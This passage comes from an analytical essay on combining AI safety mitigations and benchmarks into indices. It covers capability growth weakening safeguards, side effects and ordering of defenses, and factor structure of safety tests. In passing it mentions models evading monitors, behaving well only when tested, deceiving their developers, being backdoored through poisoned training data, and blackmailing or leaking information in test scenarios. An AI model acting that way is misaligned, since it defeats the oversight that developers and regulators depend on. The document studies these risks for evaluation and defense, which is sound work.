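A more capable model does not necessarily invalidate the index. If greater capability only attracts more attacks or makes each successful attack more harmful, $A$ and $h$ rise in the formula for $H$, every layer becomes more valuable in the same proportion, and the trade-off rates stay the same. Capability causes a problem when it weakens some safeguards more than others. Human feedback depends on people recognizing a good answer, and Dung and Mai expect it to fail once models are far enough beyond human ability. They expect representation engineering to be less affected because it works on the model's internal representations. However, a model that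 became deceptive early in training might be able to trick it.

Suppose one extra unit of human review halves the number of harmful actions by today's model that go unnoticed, and one extra unit of internal monitoring does the same. An index of effort should then weight the two equally. Now suppose a later model's work is so hard to follow that a unit of review reduces that number by only 10%, while monitoring works as well as before. A unit of monitoring is then worth about 6.6 units of review. With the old weights, a developer could replace monitoring with an equal amount of review and keep the same score, even though its model would be much less safe.

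Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a risk assessment can depend on capability. It argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument combines three kinds of claims: that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely or would do little expected harm, and that mitigations would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned.

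In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". However, they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

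The reason a risk is low matters because limited capability offers only temporary protection. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, is severely misaligned, and gets past all mitigations. The following invented probabilities describe two developers before and after each releases a more capable model. Each probability assumes the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | A now | A's next model | B now | B's next model |
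|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable of causing a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Severely misaligned | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Gets past mitigations | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| All three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Today the developers have the same total risk, so a regulator interested only in today's models could treat them alike. After the next release, A's risk is 100 times B's. If METR's judgement is right, Anthropic's position in July was more like A's than B's, at least in the source of its safety.

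The table is optimistic about A because it holds the other two probabilities fixed as capability grows. A more capable model may be better at evading monitors, and at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. If A's next model got past mitigations half the time, the total would be 1 in 40. Capability growth would then be a common cause that weakens several protections at once. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its own argument, that its models may change suddenly with scale and may be more aware of evaluations than it believes.

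Some signs suggest that this temporary protection is already shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much greater access to Anthropic's data and examined a different danger, that AI systems speed up AI research itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since its first such report. Such a rating is itself a composite index, and a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell whether the models became more capable or the safeguards became weaker.

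A developer can avoid part of this problem by calculating its index separately for each model, using catch rates measured on that model with the layers working together. The index would then be a sound measure of the layers' current protection against the tested attacks. To plan for the next model, the developer would also have to estimate how each catch rate will change with capability, which requires the full list of layers.

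## How mitigations change each other's effects

A filter leaves the model unchanged, but safety training and methods for making a model forget private data both adjust the same parameters (the internal numbers that determine the model's answers). Adding one of these methods can therefore weaken or strengthen protection the developer already has.

Fixed weights in an index can account for a side effect of this kind only if it is constant. If a privacy defense always led a model to answer 5% more harmful requests, for example, the designer of the index could lower that defense's weight by a fixed amount. But experiments have found some effects that depend on the model, some that depend on the attacker and some that depend on the other mitigations in place, and fixed weights can't account for these.

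### Side effects on other risks

Much of the early research concerned classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how a defense against one risk changes a classifier's exposure to others. Adversarial training, for example, makes a classifier harder to fool with slightly altered inputs but also helps an attacker find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Duddu and his co-authors conjecture that such side effects come from overfitting and memorization. Adversarial training widens the difference between a classifier's behavior on records it has seen and on new ones, and the attacker looks for that difference.

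Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* summarizes several studies and reports that techniques for improving one dimension of responsible AI "consistently degraded others". In experiments on facial images by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), adding noise during training to protect privacy reduced fairness and explainability, and in some configurations lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. No method improved privacy, fairness, robustness and explainability all at once. But training on more varied images improved robustness, explainability and accuracy with only minor losses of privacy and fairness, so "consistently" seems too strong even for this study. The report notes that the experiments concern specific tasks rather than general-purpose AI, and that the field has no shared framework for measuring these trade-offs.

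In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested language models with a method they call CrossRiskEval. They applied six defenses, two each for safety, fairness and privacy, to three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and added 14 defended models released by the inventors of various defenses. They compared each of the 32 defended models with its undefended original on risks that the defense did not target, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing with stereotypes or revealing email addresses. For each comparison, they used five pairs of runs and a statistical test to check whether the difference exceeded the random variation in the models' answers.

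| Defended models | Comparisons | Risk rose | Risk fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 that the team trained | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 released by others | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

The risk changed significantly in 128 of the 166 comparisons, or 77.1%. If no defense had side effects, chance would produce about eight such results, so side effects are common. Their direction is less clear, because most of the significant changes were increases in risk, but increases barely outnumbered decreases among the models that the team trained itself. The test covers only variation between answers from the same model, so training the same defense again might give a different result.

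Defenses with the same purpose had different side effects. On Llama-3.2-1B, the privacy defense NPO raised the share of harmful instructions that the model did not refuse from 37% to 50%, while the privacy defense RMU lowered it by 8% in relative terms. The same defense could also have different side effects on different models. The safety defense DPO raised the risk score for how much a model's judgments about privacy differ from people's by 28.3% on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but lowered it by 8.9% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

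Any further training changes a model, so these effects might have little to do with defenses. Meng and colleagues tested this for four of the increases by training the original models on school mathematics instead, for a similar number of steps. The risk fell in two cases, and in the other two it rose by less than under the defense (10.1% against 35.7%, and 19.9% against 56.3%). Further training alone may therefore explain part of some increases, but it probably doesn't fully explain any of the four.

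#### Weak tests and strong attackers

Some increases in risk appeared only under stronger tests. With a defense called Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.2-1B failed to refuse 31.4% fewer direct requests for private information, but testers' success rate at extracting real email addresses from its training data rose by 13.0%. On a Mistral model, the same defense didn't change the failure rate on direct requests, while extraction rose by 60.1%. An index that averaged the two relative changes for the Llama model would show a 9% improvement, and could lead a company worried about extraction to choose the model more vulnerable to it.

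Which of two defenses works better can also depend on how strong the attack is. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for measuring side effects and uses it to study backdoors in Llama-3.2-3B. The attacker adds a trigger word to some of the training texts and gives them all the same label, so that the model learns to assign that label to any text containing the trigger. ONION, a defense designed for this attack, deletes words that look out of place. Differentially private training is instead meant to limit how much the model can learn from any single record. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, with private training at the stricter of two privacy settings.

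| Poisoned records, out of 67,349 | No defense | ONION | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98–99% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 8.1% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 8.3% | 98.6% |

Private training gives better protection than ONION against 67 poisoned records and almost none against 3,367. It limits each record's influence, which works against a few unusual records but not against thousands that push the model in the same direction. Waheed and colleagues point out that testing at only one level of poisoning would make the defense look better or worse than it is. The relative value of the two defenses depends on the attacker's effort, which is outside the bundle, so the bundle is not separable and no fixed weights are right for every attacker.

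### When a later defense undoes an earlier one

Developers often add defenses one at a time. A company might train a model to refuse harmful requests, release it, and then receive a legal demand to delete someone's data. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such sequences with a method called ConflictEval. Some of them also worked on CrossRiskEval.

They used six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, a smaller and a larger one from each, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They first taught every model facts about fictitious authors, so that there would be something to forget. They then applied six defenses in pairs:

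- For safety, DPO trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and CAT trains it to stay safe when someone disturbs its inputs.
- For privacy, NPO makes the text to be forgotten less likely, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of it.
- For fairness, Unbias makes the model unlearn stereotypes, and TV (task-vector editing) subtracts a change in parameters associated with bias.

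Each defense can be applied before or after any of the four that target a different risk, which gives 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 across all models. Safety risk is the share of 404 dangerous prompts that the model answers harmfully. Privacy risk measures how well the model can still complete the answers it should have forgotten, and fairness risk measures its preference for or against stereotypes.

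Let $M_0$ be the original model, $M_1$ the model after the first defense and $M_2$ the model after both. Let $S$ be the score for the risk that the first defense targets. The *Relative Regression Rate* is

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{S(M_2) - S(M_1)}{S(M_0) - S(M_1)}.$$

The denominator of the RRR is the improvement from the first defense, and the numerator is how much of that improvement the second defense takes away. On the smaller Llama, DPO reduced safety risk from 0.654 to 0.467. Adding NPO raised it to 0.510, which undid about 23% of the improvement (an RRR of 0.228). An RRR of 1 would mean the risk had returned to its original level. A negative RRR means the second defense reduced the first risk further.

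Meng and colleagues call a pair of defenses a conflict if the second defense reduces the risk it targets while the risk targeted by the first rises. They found 57 conflicts among the 144 pairs: 30 of the 48 that began with a fairness defense, 18 of the 48 that began with safety, and 9 of the 48 that began with privacy. In every conflict, a developer that measured only the second defense's target risk would have concluded that the defense worked.

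In the 57 conflicts, the second defense reversed between 0.04% and 80% of the earlier improvement, and in 31 of them it reversed more than 10%. The largest reversal occurred when DPO was followed by Unbias on the smaller Gemma. One defense, CAT, accounts for much of the difference between the three groups. CAT came after a fairness defense in 12 of the pairs, and all 12 were conflicts, with RRRs from 0.19 to 0.72. Half of the other 36 pairs that began with a fairness defense were conflicts.

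In 81 of the 87 pairs without a conflict, the second defense further reduced the risk that the first one targeted, though sometimes negligibly. In the other six, that risk did not change. On the larger Qwen, for example, DPO reduced safety risk from 0.681 to 0.553, and TV, a fairness defense, then reduced it to 0.187. An index that added up defenses would have underestimated that model's safety. Meng and colleagues trained each pair only once, so the counts describe these runs and are not estimates of how often each pair would conflict if retrained.

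#### Rates that change sign

The published scores are enough to calculate how much safety risk changes for each unit of privacy risk a defense removes. The table shows the result for NPO added after DPO.

| Model | Safety risk, before and after NPO | Privacy risk, before and after NPO | Change in safety risk per unit of privacy risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama | 0.467 → 0.510 | 0.701 → 0.056 | +0.07 |
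| Larger Llama | 0.529 → 0.409 | 0.988 → 0.033 | −0.13 |
| Smaller Gemma | 0.405 → 0.519 | 0.976 → 0.051 | +0.12 |
| Larger Gemma | 0.267 → 0.144 | 0.992 → 0.031 | −0.13 |
| Smaller Qwen | 0.447 → 0.388 | 0.184 → 0.077 | −0.56 |
| Larger Qwen | 0.553 → 0.545 | 0.817 → 0.815 | too small a change in privacy risk |

On the smaller Llama, NPO reduced privacy risk by 0.645 units and raised safety risk by 0.0425 units, or about 0.07 for each unit of privacy risk removed. On the larger Llama, it lowered safety risk by about 0.13 for each unit of privacy risk removed. No fixed weight for NPO in an index of protection against harmful requests would be right for both models, because the weight would have to be negative for the smaller one and positive for the larger one.

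These rates measure the technique's effects rather than how a developer values the two risks. On the smaller Llama, a developer should add NPO only if one unit of safety risk matters less to it than about 15 units of privacy risk (0.645 divided by 0.0425). On the larger Llama, it should add NPO however it weighs the two risks, because both fall. The increase in safety risk on the smaller Llama is only about 17 of the 404 prompts, and a second training run might have turned it into a decrease. The increase on the smaller Gemma is about 46 prompts, which would be harder to attribute to chance.

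A separate index for each model would not solve the problem, because the rate can change sign on a single model. In ConflictEval, NPO alone reduced the smaller Llama's safety risk from 0.654 to 0.542, but NPO applied after DPO raised it. But in CrossRiskEval, NPO alone made the same base model refuse fewer harmful instructions. The two experiments used different tests, and only ConflictEval first taught the model about fictitious authors. Either difference might explain the contradiction, but the contradiction suggests that even the sign of a side effect should not be assumed to stay the same in a different setting.

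How much a defense reduces the risk it targets can also depend on which defenses are already in place. On the smaller Llama, NPO alone reduced privacy risk by 0.630. CAT alone reduced it by 0.569, although CAT is a safety defense, and adding NPO after CAT reduced it by only another 0.036. NPO therefore reduced privacy risk about 17 times as much alone as it did after CAT.

This interaction, like the one between human review and automated flags, means that a weighted sum cannot measure protection, but it does not rule out using a composite to plan a budget.

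### The order of mitigations

Applying the same two defenses in a different order can produce a very different model. In Hicks's theorem, by contrast, a household gets the same enjoyment from its coffee and bread whichever it buys first.

| Model and defenses | Safety risk | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama, no defense | 0.654 | 0.704 |
| Smaller Llama, DPO then NPO | 0.510 | 0.056 |
| Smaller Llama, NPO then DPO | 0.259 | 0.073 |
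| Larger Llama, no defense | 0.705 | 0.989 |
| Larger Llama, DPO then NPO | 0.409 | 0.033 |
| Larger Llama, NPO then DPO | 0.672 | 0.253 |

On the smaller Llama, applying NPO before DPO leaves half as much safety risk as the reverse order, but slightly more privacy risk. On the larger Llama, applying DPO first leaves less of both risks. A developer who weighted the two risks equally and copied the best order from the smaller model to the larger one would end up with risks that sum to 0.93 on the larger model, instead of 0.44.

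Adding two mitigations' separate effects can overestimate or underestimate their combined effect. On the smaller Llama, DPO alone reduces safety risk by 0.187 and NPO alone reduces it by 0.111. Adding these reductions gives an expected risk of 0.356 with both, but the actual risk is 0.510 when they are applied in one order and 0.259 in the other.

A more complicated formula would not help. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the changes that defenses $A$ and $B$ make to a model $M$, and let $I(x_A, x_B)$ be any index of the amounts of the two defenses. The amounts are the same in both orders, so the index has the same value for

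$$T_B(T_A(M)) \quad \text{and} \quad T_A(T_B(M)).$$

If these two models cause different amounts of harm, then no sum, product, minimum or other function of the amounts of each mitigation can measure harm exactly. An exact index would also have to record the order in which the mitigations were applied, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Six mitigations that are each present or absent form 64 combinations, but there are 1,957 ways to apply any number of them in order.

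Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) measure this problem in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*. Their *order sensitivity* is the absolute difference between a model's scores under the two possible orders of a pair of interventions. For safety risk in the table above, it is 0.25 on the smaller Llama and 0.26 on the larger. They tested 417 combinations of methods, mainly on Llama-3 8B. The methods correct facts, remove dangerous knowledge or compress the model so that it needs fewer computing resources, and their order often had a large effect. Compressing the model by deleting parameters generally worked better before correcting facts than after. Among methods that compress by storing parameters less precisely, one worked better before the corrections and another after them.

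Compressing a model also made it harder to remove dangerous knowledge from it, so a decision to save computing power can change how well a mitigation works. Kolbeinsson and colleagues add that a model's score on a general knowledge test does not reliably show whether such interventions have interfered with each other.

#### When the sequence can be ignored

The effects of some mitigations don't depend on their order. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses that work while a model is running, and combined them in two ways. When any one of a group of guard models can block a request or an answer, the result is the same whichever runs first, provided they all check the same text. Order may still affect the running cost, as when a cheap classifier screens traffic for an expensive one.

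The effects of defenses that rewrite the user's prompt depend on their order, because each defense works on the text the previous one produced. Luo and Han tested two of these defenses, SR and ICD, on the older models Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Applying SR first reduced successful attacks by 21.9%. Applying ICD first reduced them by 30.5%, but the quality of ordinary answers fell further, by 13.9% instead of 9.7%. An index could therefore ignore the order of guards, but not the order of prompt rewriting or training.

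A developer that can choose the order of its mitigations can also avoid the problem by always using the best order. The value of a set of mitigations then depends only on their amounts, so Hicks's theorem applies again. The order becomes part of the developer's technology, like the arrangement of the two classifiers at Anthropic.

This solution works for a developer planning a new model, but not always for one updating an old model. If a company has already applied DPO to the smaller Llama when it receives a demand to delete data, it cannot apply NPO first without going back to the original model and repeating the safety training. Two companies could therefore apply the same mitigations in the same amounts and have different levels of safety because the demands arrived at different times. A regulator could still compare them by testing the finished models, since an evaluation measures a model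 as it is, regardless of how it was trained.

### Avoiding conflicts

Researchers can predict some conflicts between defenses before training a model. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a method for this called Def\Con, which checks whether the later defense suppresses something the earlier one relies on or overwrites the changes the earlier one made. For example, a company might watermark a classifier by training it to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, which lets the company recognize stolen copies. Adversarial training can later suppress these answers and destroy the watermark.

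Def\Con had a balanced accuracy of 86% on 30 combinations that nobody had tested before. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on combinations that work and the accuracy on those that do not, so guessing would score 50%. A simpler rule, that defenses are compatible if and only if they apply at different stages of a model's development, scored 36%. However, the tests used classifiers, and it is unclear how well the two questions would predict conflicts in a chatbot, where it is harder to say what a defense relies on.

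Training can also prevent some conflicts. In 11 of the ConflictEval cases, Meng and colleagues measured how far each defense moved the model's internal activity along a direction associated with the first risk. The two defenses moved the activity opposite ways in all eight cases where the first risk rose again, and the same way in the three where it did not.

They then modified the training of the second defense. Let $a$ be the first defense's shift on a given example, and $b$ the second's. The new method adds a penalty proportional to

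$$\max(-ab,\, 0)^2,$$

which is zero when the two shifts have the same sign and grows when the second reverses the first. In six conflicts chosen from the 11 cases, the penalty brought the RRR to zero or below, and the second defense kept at least 96.9% of its own benefit. For DPO followed by NPO on the smaller Gemma, the RRR fell from 0.697 to 0. A different method from the CrossRiskEval team, which freezes the parameters of 52 to 165 neurons involved in both risks, reversed between 35% and 196% of the unwanted increase in five cases.

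These results are promising, but the teams tested their own methods on a few selected cases. Removing a conflict between two defenses also does not remove their interaction. For DPO followed by NPO on the smaller Llama, the RRR changed from 0.228 to −0.434, so NPO now strengthened the earlier protection considerably. This is good for safety, but an index that added up the two defenses' separate effects could still be wrong.

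The evidence from newer models is more encouraging. Luo and Han selected three combinations of defenses using older models, then tested them on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with mostly new harmful requests.

| Combination | Attacks prevented, older models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five guards and a prompt rewriter | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Four guards | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
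| Two guards | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

The combinations ranked in the same order on every set of models, so an index of protection built on the older models would have ranked them correctly on the newer ones. Their side effects varied more between models. The largest combination reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 9.2% on the models used to select it, but improved it by 1.4% on GPT-5.4-mini. It also blocked 7.6% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, none of which GPT-5.4-mini had refused without it.

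Both newer models are small commercial ones, and no defense in this test retrained the model, so the test provides little evidence about the conflicts in ConflictEval. Luo and Han also tried the strongest commercial models available to them, but their attacks almost never succeeded even without added defenses, which left too little to measure. Those models contain several layers of the developer's own protection that an outsider cannot remove or reorder, so the developer may be the only one able to run a test like ConflictEval on the most capable models.

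## Whether safety evaluations measure one thing

A regulator who doesn't know how a developer trained a model can still test the model. If every safety test measured the same underlying trait, combining the scores would be easy, because models that did well on one test would do well on the others, and almost any weights would rank them in the same order. Psychologists developed methods for checking whether tests measure a single trait when they argued over whether intelligence is one ability or several, and researchers now apply these methods to safety benchmarks.

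### Looking for a common trait

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests. Suppose students sit exams in algebra, geometry, French and Spanish. If the two maths scores rise and fall together, and so do the two language scores, but maths scores barely predict language scores, then two underlying traits (called factors) explain the results better than one. With a single factor, each score is

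$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i,$$

where $f$ is the student's level of the trait, $\lambda_i$ is the *loading* of test $i$ on it, and $e_i$ is whatever is specific to that test. If all the scores and $f$ have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72, and loadings of 0.9 and −0.8 give −0.72. Two tests with a strong negative correlation may therefore measure the same trait in opposite directions.

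Item response theory works with the individual questions, or items. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model with an ability of 1 passes an item with a difficulty of 1 half the time, whatever the item's discrimination. With a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 2 passes that item 88% of the time and one with an ability of 0 passes it 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, those figures are 62% and 38%, so a pass provides much less information about the model's ability.

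### Strictness, truthfulness and context

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers to eight benchmarks, with 5,255 items, from up to 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fit badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.06, was 0.32. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%.

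They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and contextual harm have a correlation of 0.65, while strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated. The exact number of factors is uncertain because some criteria point to two and others to three, and even a three-factor model does not meet the usual RMSEA limit. The team treats only the existence of at least two factors as firmly established.

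A benchmark's purpose does not reliably predict which factor it belongs to. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, but it groups with TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, rather than with the main refusal tests. Models that score higher on AHB, another refusal benchmark, tend to score lower on TruthfulQA (correlation −0.56).

Narrower tests can come closer to measuring one trait. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that one dimension dominates the results on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, with an eigenvalue ratio of 7.37. (An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation a dimension accounts for.) The study concludes that models refuse very different kinds of harmful requests mainly through a shared mechanism. This is compatible with the result for the eight benchmarks, since a general tendency to refuse could explain how models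 respond to harmful requests without explaining how truthful they are.

### Reversing one test

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes an item by answering it. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain harmful requests, and a model passes by refusing. Across models, the two refusal tests have a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77. The three correlations in this group average

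$$\frac{0.89 - 0.77 - 0.67}{3} \approx -0.18.$$

If OR-Bench-Hard instead gives a point for each refusal, its two correlations change sign and the average rises to 0.78. This makes the composite much easier to measure from the same data. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked models using 25 informative items chosen for each model, the rank correlation with the full-test ranking was 0.79 for the original composite and 0.96 for the reversed one. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard also improved recovery of the average of all eight benchmarks, from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random items. That gain was larger than the gain from any of their methods for choosing better items.

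The reversed composite measures strictness well but is a poor guide for most buyers. The average pass rates of three extreme models on the three tests illustrate this.

| Model | Original composite | Reversed composite |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only harmful requests | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Refuses everything | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Refuses nothing | 0.33 | 0.00 |

A buyer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones should use the original composite, because it ranks the ideal model first, while the reversed composite ranks a useless one first.

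Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call a composite of opposing tests incoherent. That is fair if the composite is supposed to measure a trait, but an index for a decision only has to match the decision-maker's objective. Separability is a condition on trade-off rates, and it allows any correlation between the members of a bundle. A food budget can sensibly combine bread and coffee even if a family's spending on one doesn't predict its spending on the other. However, when correlations are low, an index needs more test items to measure precisely, and two models with the same score are more likely to have different strengths.

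### Tests that nearly every model passes

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) weights five benchmarks equally, but some affect its rankings much more than others. BBQ measures social bias with multiple-choice questions. SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 plainly harmful requests, and HarmBench contains a harder set. AnthropicRedTeam contains conversations in which people tried to draw out harmful behaviour. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. Two language models grade the answers on every benchmark except BBQ, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

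A benchmark is *saturated* when nearly every model passes nearly every item. Kaiyom and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024. In a later release with 81 models, Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates of 92% to 94% on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, compared with 67% on HarmBench. New benchmarks can also be too easy for the strongest models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) cannot distinguish GPT-5.5 from Claude Opus 4.8, because both scored 1.00, although it still separates weaker models well (Mistral Large scored 0.17).

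Saturation changes how much each test influences a ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a dean who gives equal weight to professors' scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the three scores are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance of the total, and teaching and administration for 11% each. A professor's rank then depends mainly on publications.

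Psychologists call this influence the *effective weight*. For an index $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, it is

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(y,\, w_i x_i)}{\operatorname{var}(y)},$$

and the effective weights of all the components add up to 1. The table applies the formula to the HELM Safety scores that the Future of Life Institute published for six models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

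| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40–0.98 | 20% | 82% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92–1.00 | 20% | 9% |
| BBQ | 0.93–0.99 | 20% | 5% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.96–1.00 | 20% | 4% |
| XSTest | 0.95–0.99 | 20% | less than 1% |

HarmBench alone ranks these six models in the same order as the average, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick change places. Their HarmBench scores differ by only 0.01. Six models are a small sample, and Paruolo and colleagues warn that effective weights can be negative, which makes them unreliable as literal shares. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figures, because scores on four of the five tests barely vary between models.

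The trade-off rate in the index is still one to one, so a model that loses a point on BBQ can make up for it with a point on HarmBench. Saturation only limits how many points a model can gain. Grok-4 could raise its average by 0.016 with a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests and by 0.12 with a perfect score on HarmBench.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation gives all five tests the same variance, but it also changes the trade-off rate between them. Among these six models, HarmBench scores vary about 17.5 times as much as XSTest scores, so one point on XSTest would offset 17.5 points on HarmBench, an exchange few buyers would accept. Equal variances would not guarantee equal influence either. If all three scores in the dean's example had the same variance, but teaching and administration had a correlation of 0.7, those two would each have an effective weight of 39%, against 23% for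 publications. Several similar refusal tests in one index gain extra influence in the same way.

### Inside HarmBench

HarmBench largely determines the HELM Safety ranking, so it matters whether HarmBench measures one trait. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the 81 models' results on 398 items and predicted them from the rest. They judged the predictions by log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the actual result. Perfect predictions score 0, and assigning 50% to every outcome scores 0.693.

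With one ability per model, the two-parameter formula had a log-loss of 0.470. A version with three abilities, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text, had a log-loss of 0.258. This gap overstates the evidence for several traits, because the one-ability formula performed unusually badly. A simpler one-ability formula that gives every item the same discrimination reached 0.330, and one that allows each item a minimum pass rate reached 0.322. The three-ability version's log-loss was 0.064 lower than the better of these, less than a third of the original gap. This reduction was consistent across all five random divisions of the data.

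The copyright items explain much of the difference. Whether a model can reproduce a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it memorized them in training, which has little to do with how it responds to a request for a weapon. When Stewart and colleagues removed those items, assuming one ability gave a log-loss of 0.293 and assuming two gave 0.278. Direct and contextual requests still seem to differ slightly.

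Mixing these kinds of items can also distort comparisons between companies. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability, 13 items differed between the companies by more than chance would explain. When the team matched models separately on the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. We would expect this if the companies' models have different strengths that a single score combines. The matching may also have hidden some real differences.

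One dimension still predicts individual answers quite well. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page reports results for a one-dimensional model on the same HELM data. Given one passed and one failed result it had not seen, the model assigned the higher probability to the passed one 92.4% of the time. This doesn't contradict Stewart and colleagues, because a single trait can predict most answers while missing a consistent pattern in the rest. A buyer worried about copyright would need to know about that pattern.

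### Agents and capability

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, have even less in common. Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. AgentHarm consists of harmful tasks, R-Judge has a model judge records of other agents' work, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its data. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and a standard check on 18 models found no common factor.

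An early result on seven models suggested a trade-off, because those that refused more harmful tasks on AgentHarm were worse at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge (rank correlation −0.64). On 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The result for 18 models is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer is left out. An index weighted using the first seven models would have built in a trade-off that was probably due to chance.

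Safety scores might also rise together only because more capable models do better on every test, in which case a safety index could rise each year without any work on safety. Wang and colleagues compared safety scores with scores on two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, and found that the correlation depends on how the same safety benchmark is scored. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was +0.71 for balanced accuracy, which counts safe and unsafe records equally, but only +0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe.

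R-Judge's official score has another flaw. It is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 language models with valid results scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

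The relationship with capability also varies between kinds of safety. Models with more knowledge completed more ordinary tasks (+0.60), but in fictional scenarios they were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). That correlation weakened to −0.16 on a larger set of 40 models. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks was +0.08 on the original models and +0.34 on the larger set. Capability can therefore explain a good part of a particular safety score, but its relationship with safety is too inconsistent to explain safety scores in general. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, also describes safety and capability as only partly correlated, and reports that safety training reduced vulnerability more than greater capability alone would predict.

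One relationship remained after adjusting for capability. AgentHarm scores correlated with jailbreak resistance at +0.72 across 19 models, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so an index limited to that behaviour has better support than an index of overall agent safety.

### The same answers under different graders

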